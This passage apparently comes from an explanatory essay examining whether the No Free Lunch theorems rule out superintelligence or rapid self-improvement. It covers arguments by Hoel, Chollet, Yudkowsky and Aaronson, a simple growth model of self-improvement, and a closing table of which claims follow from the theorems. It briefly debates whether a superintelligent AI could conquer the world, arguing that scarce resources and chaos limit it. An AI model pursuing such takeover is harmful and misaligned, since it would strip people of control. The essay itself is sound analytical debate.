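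Hoel later added a note to his essay. He still believes true superintelligence is impossible, but he accepts that individual AI systems can now do well at many tasks without switching between separate modules. He also expects to see AI with human-like generality in his lifetime.

In a companion essay, *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, Hoel drops the principle for the sake of argument and imagines a system 100 times smarter than a human at everything humans do. He argues that it still couldn't conquer the world. A superb chess player who starts with only a king and pawns will lose to an ordinary opponent with a full set of pieces, and no amount of intelligence makes next week's weather fully predictable. These arguments depend on scarce resources, missing data and chaotic systems, not on the theorem. Such constraints may limit what a superintelligence could achieve, but they don't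 show that nobody could build one.

### The opposite error

If the theorem doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, it still doesn't follow that one will happen, or that self-improvement will be fast or have no limit. Drawing those conclusions would be the same kind of mistake as Chollet's.

In a simple model of self-improvement, a system's ability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A^p, where the exponent p describes how much greater ability speeds up further improvement. If p is 0, ability grows in a straight line, as Chollet claims of science, and reaches 11 after ten units of time. If p is 1/2, it reaches 36 in the same time. If p is 1, growth is exponential and ability reaches about 22,000. If p is 2, the formula gives an infinite value after one unit of time, so the model must break down before then. All four cases are possible in a world with plenty of structure, where the theorem's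 tie doesn't apply, so the theorem doesn't settle which one would occur. The value of p depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, and on everything else that research needs.

None of Chollet's critics discussed here makes this mistake outright. Yudkowsky says he isn't trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion, and he accepts that the speed of light and the supply of atoms would eventually stop any growth. But he rejects the inference that bounded growth would be harmless, noting that a protective suit wouldn't help anyone near a supernova, even though a supernova isn't infinitely hot.

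The blog post on organic lunches similarly grants that intelligence can't be infinite and that there is little evidence for exponential improvement, but it argues that even linear or irregular growth could become too fast for people to follow. Aaronson finds Chollet's confidence as unwarranted as the near-certainty of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the idea that technological progress will soon accelerate beyond human understanding. He doesn't suggest that Kurzweil based his view on the theorem.

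The closest example is an introductory article by AISafety.info, a site about the risks of AI. It correctly explains that AGI has to perform well only in our universe, not in every possible one. It then adds that the theorems haven't stopped humans from exploiting the universe's structure and won't stop artificial systems "from doing so much more effectively". This is right about the theorems, but a reader could easily take it as a prediction that artificial systems will do much better, which would need separate evidence. Even read that way, it implies nothing about how fast they will improve or whether their improvement has a limit.

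| Claim | Does it follow from the theorems? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No black-box search beats blind search on average over all functions with equal weight | Yes, if neither repeats a query and only the values obtained count | Nothing |
| Nobody can rank two methods without specifying which problems count | Yes, when the methods tie under equal weights | Nothing |
| No system could beat humans at every task people care about | No | Evidence that gains on some of these tasks force losses on others |
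| A specialist will always beat a general system at its own task | No | Equal resources, and too little shared structure for the general system to catch up |
| No system can improve without limit | No | A ceiling set by the problems, by noise or by physical resources |
| An intelligence explosion is impossible | No | Bottlenecks that slow improvement and that a more capable system can't get around |
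| A system can improve itself because the world has structure | No | Structure that suits its methods, and a reliable way to test changes |
| Self-improvement will be fast | No | Evidence that improvements don't quickly become harder to find, and that experiments and computing power keep pace |
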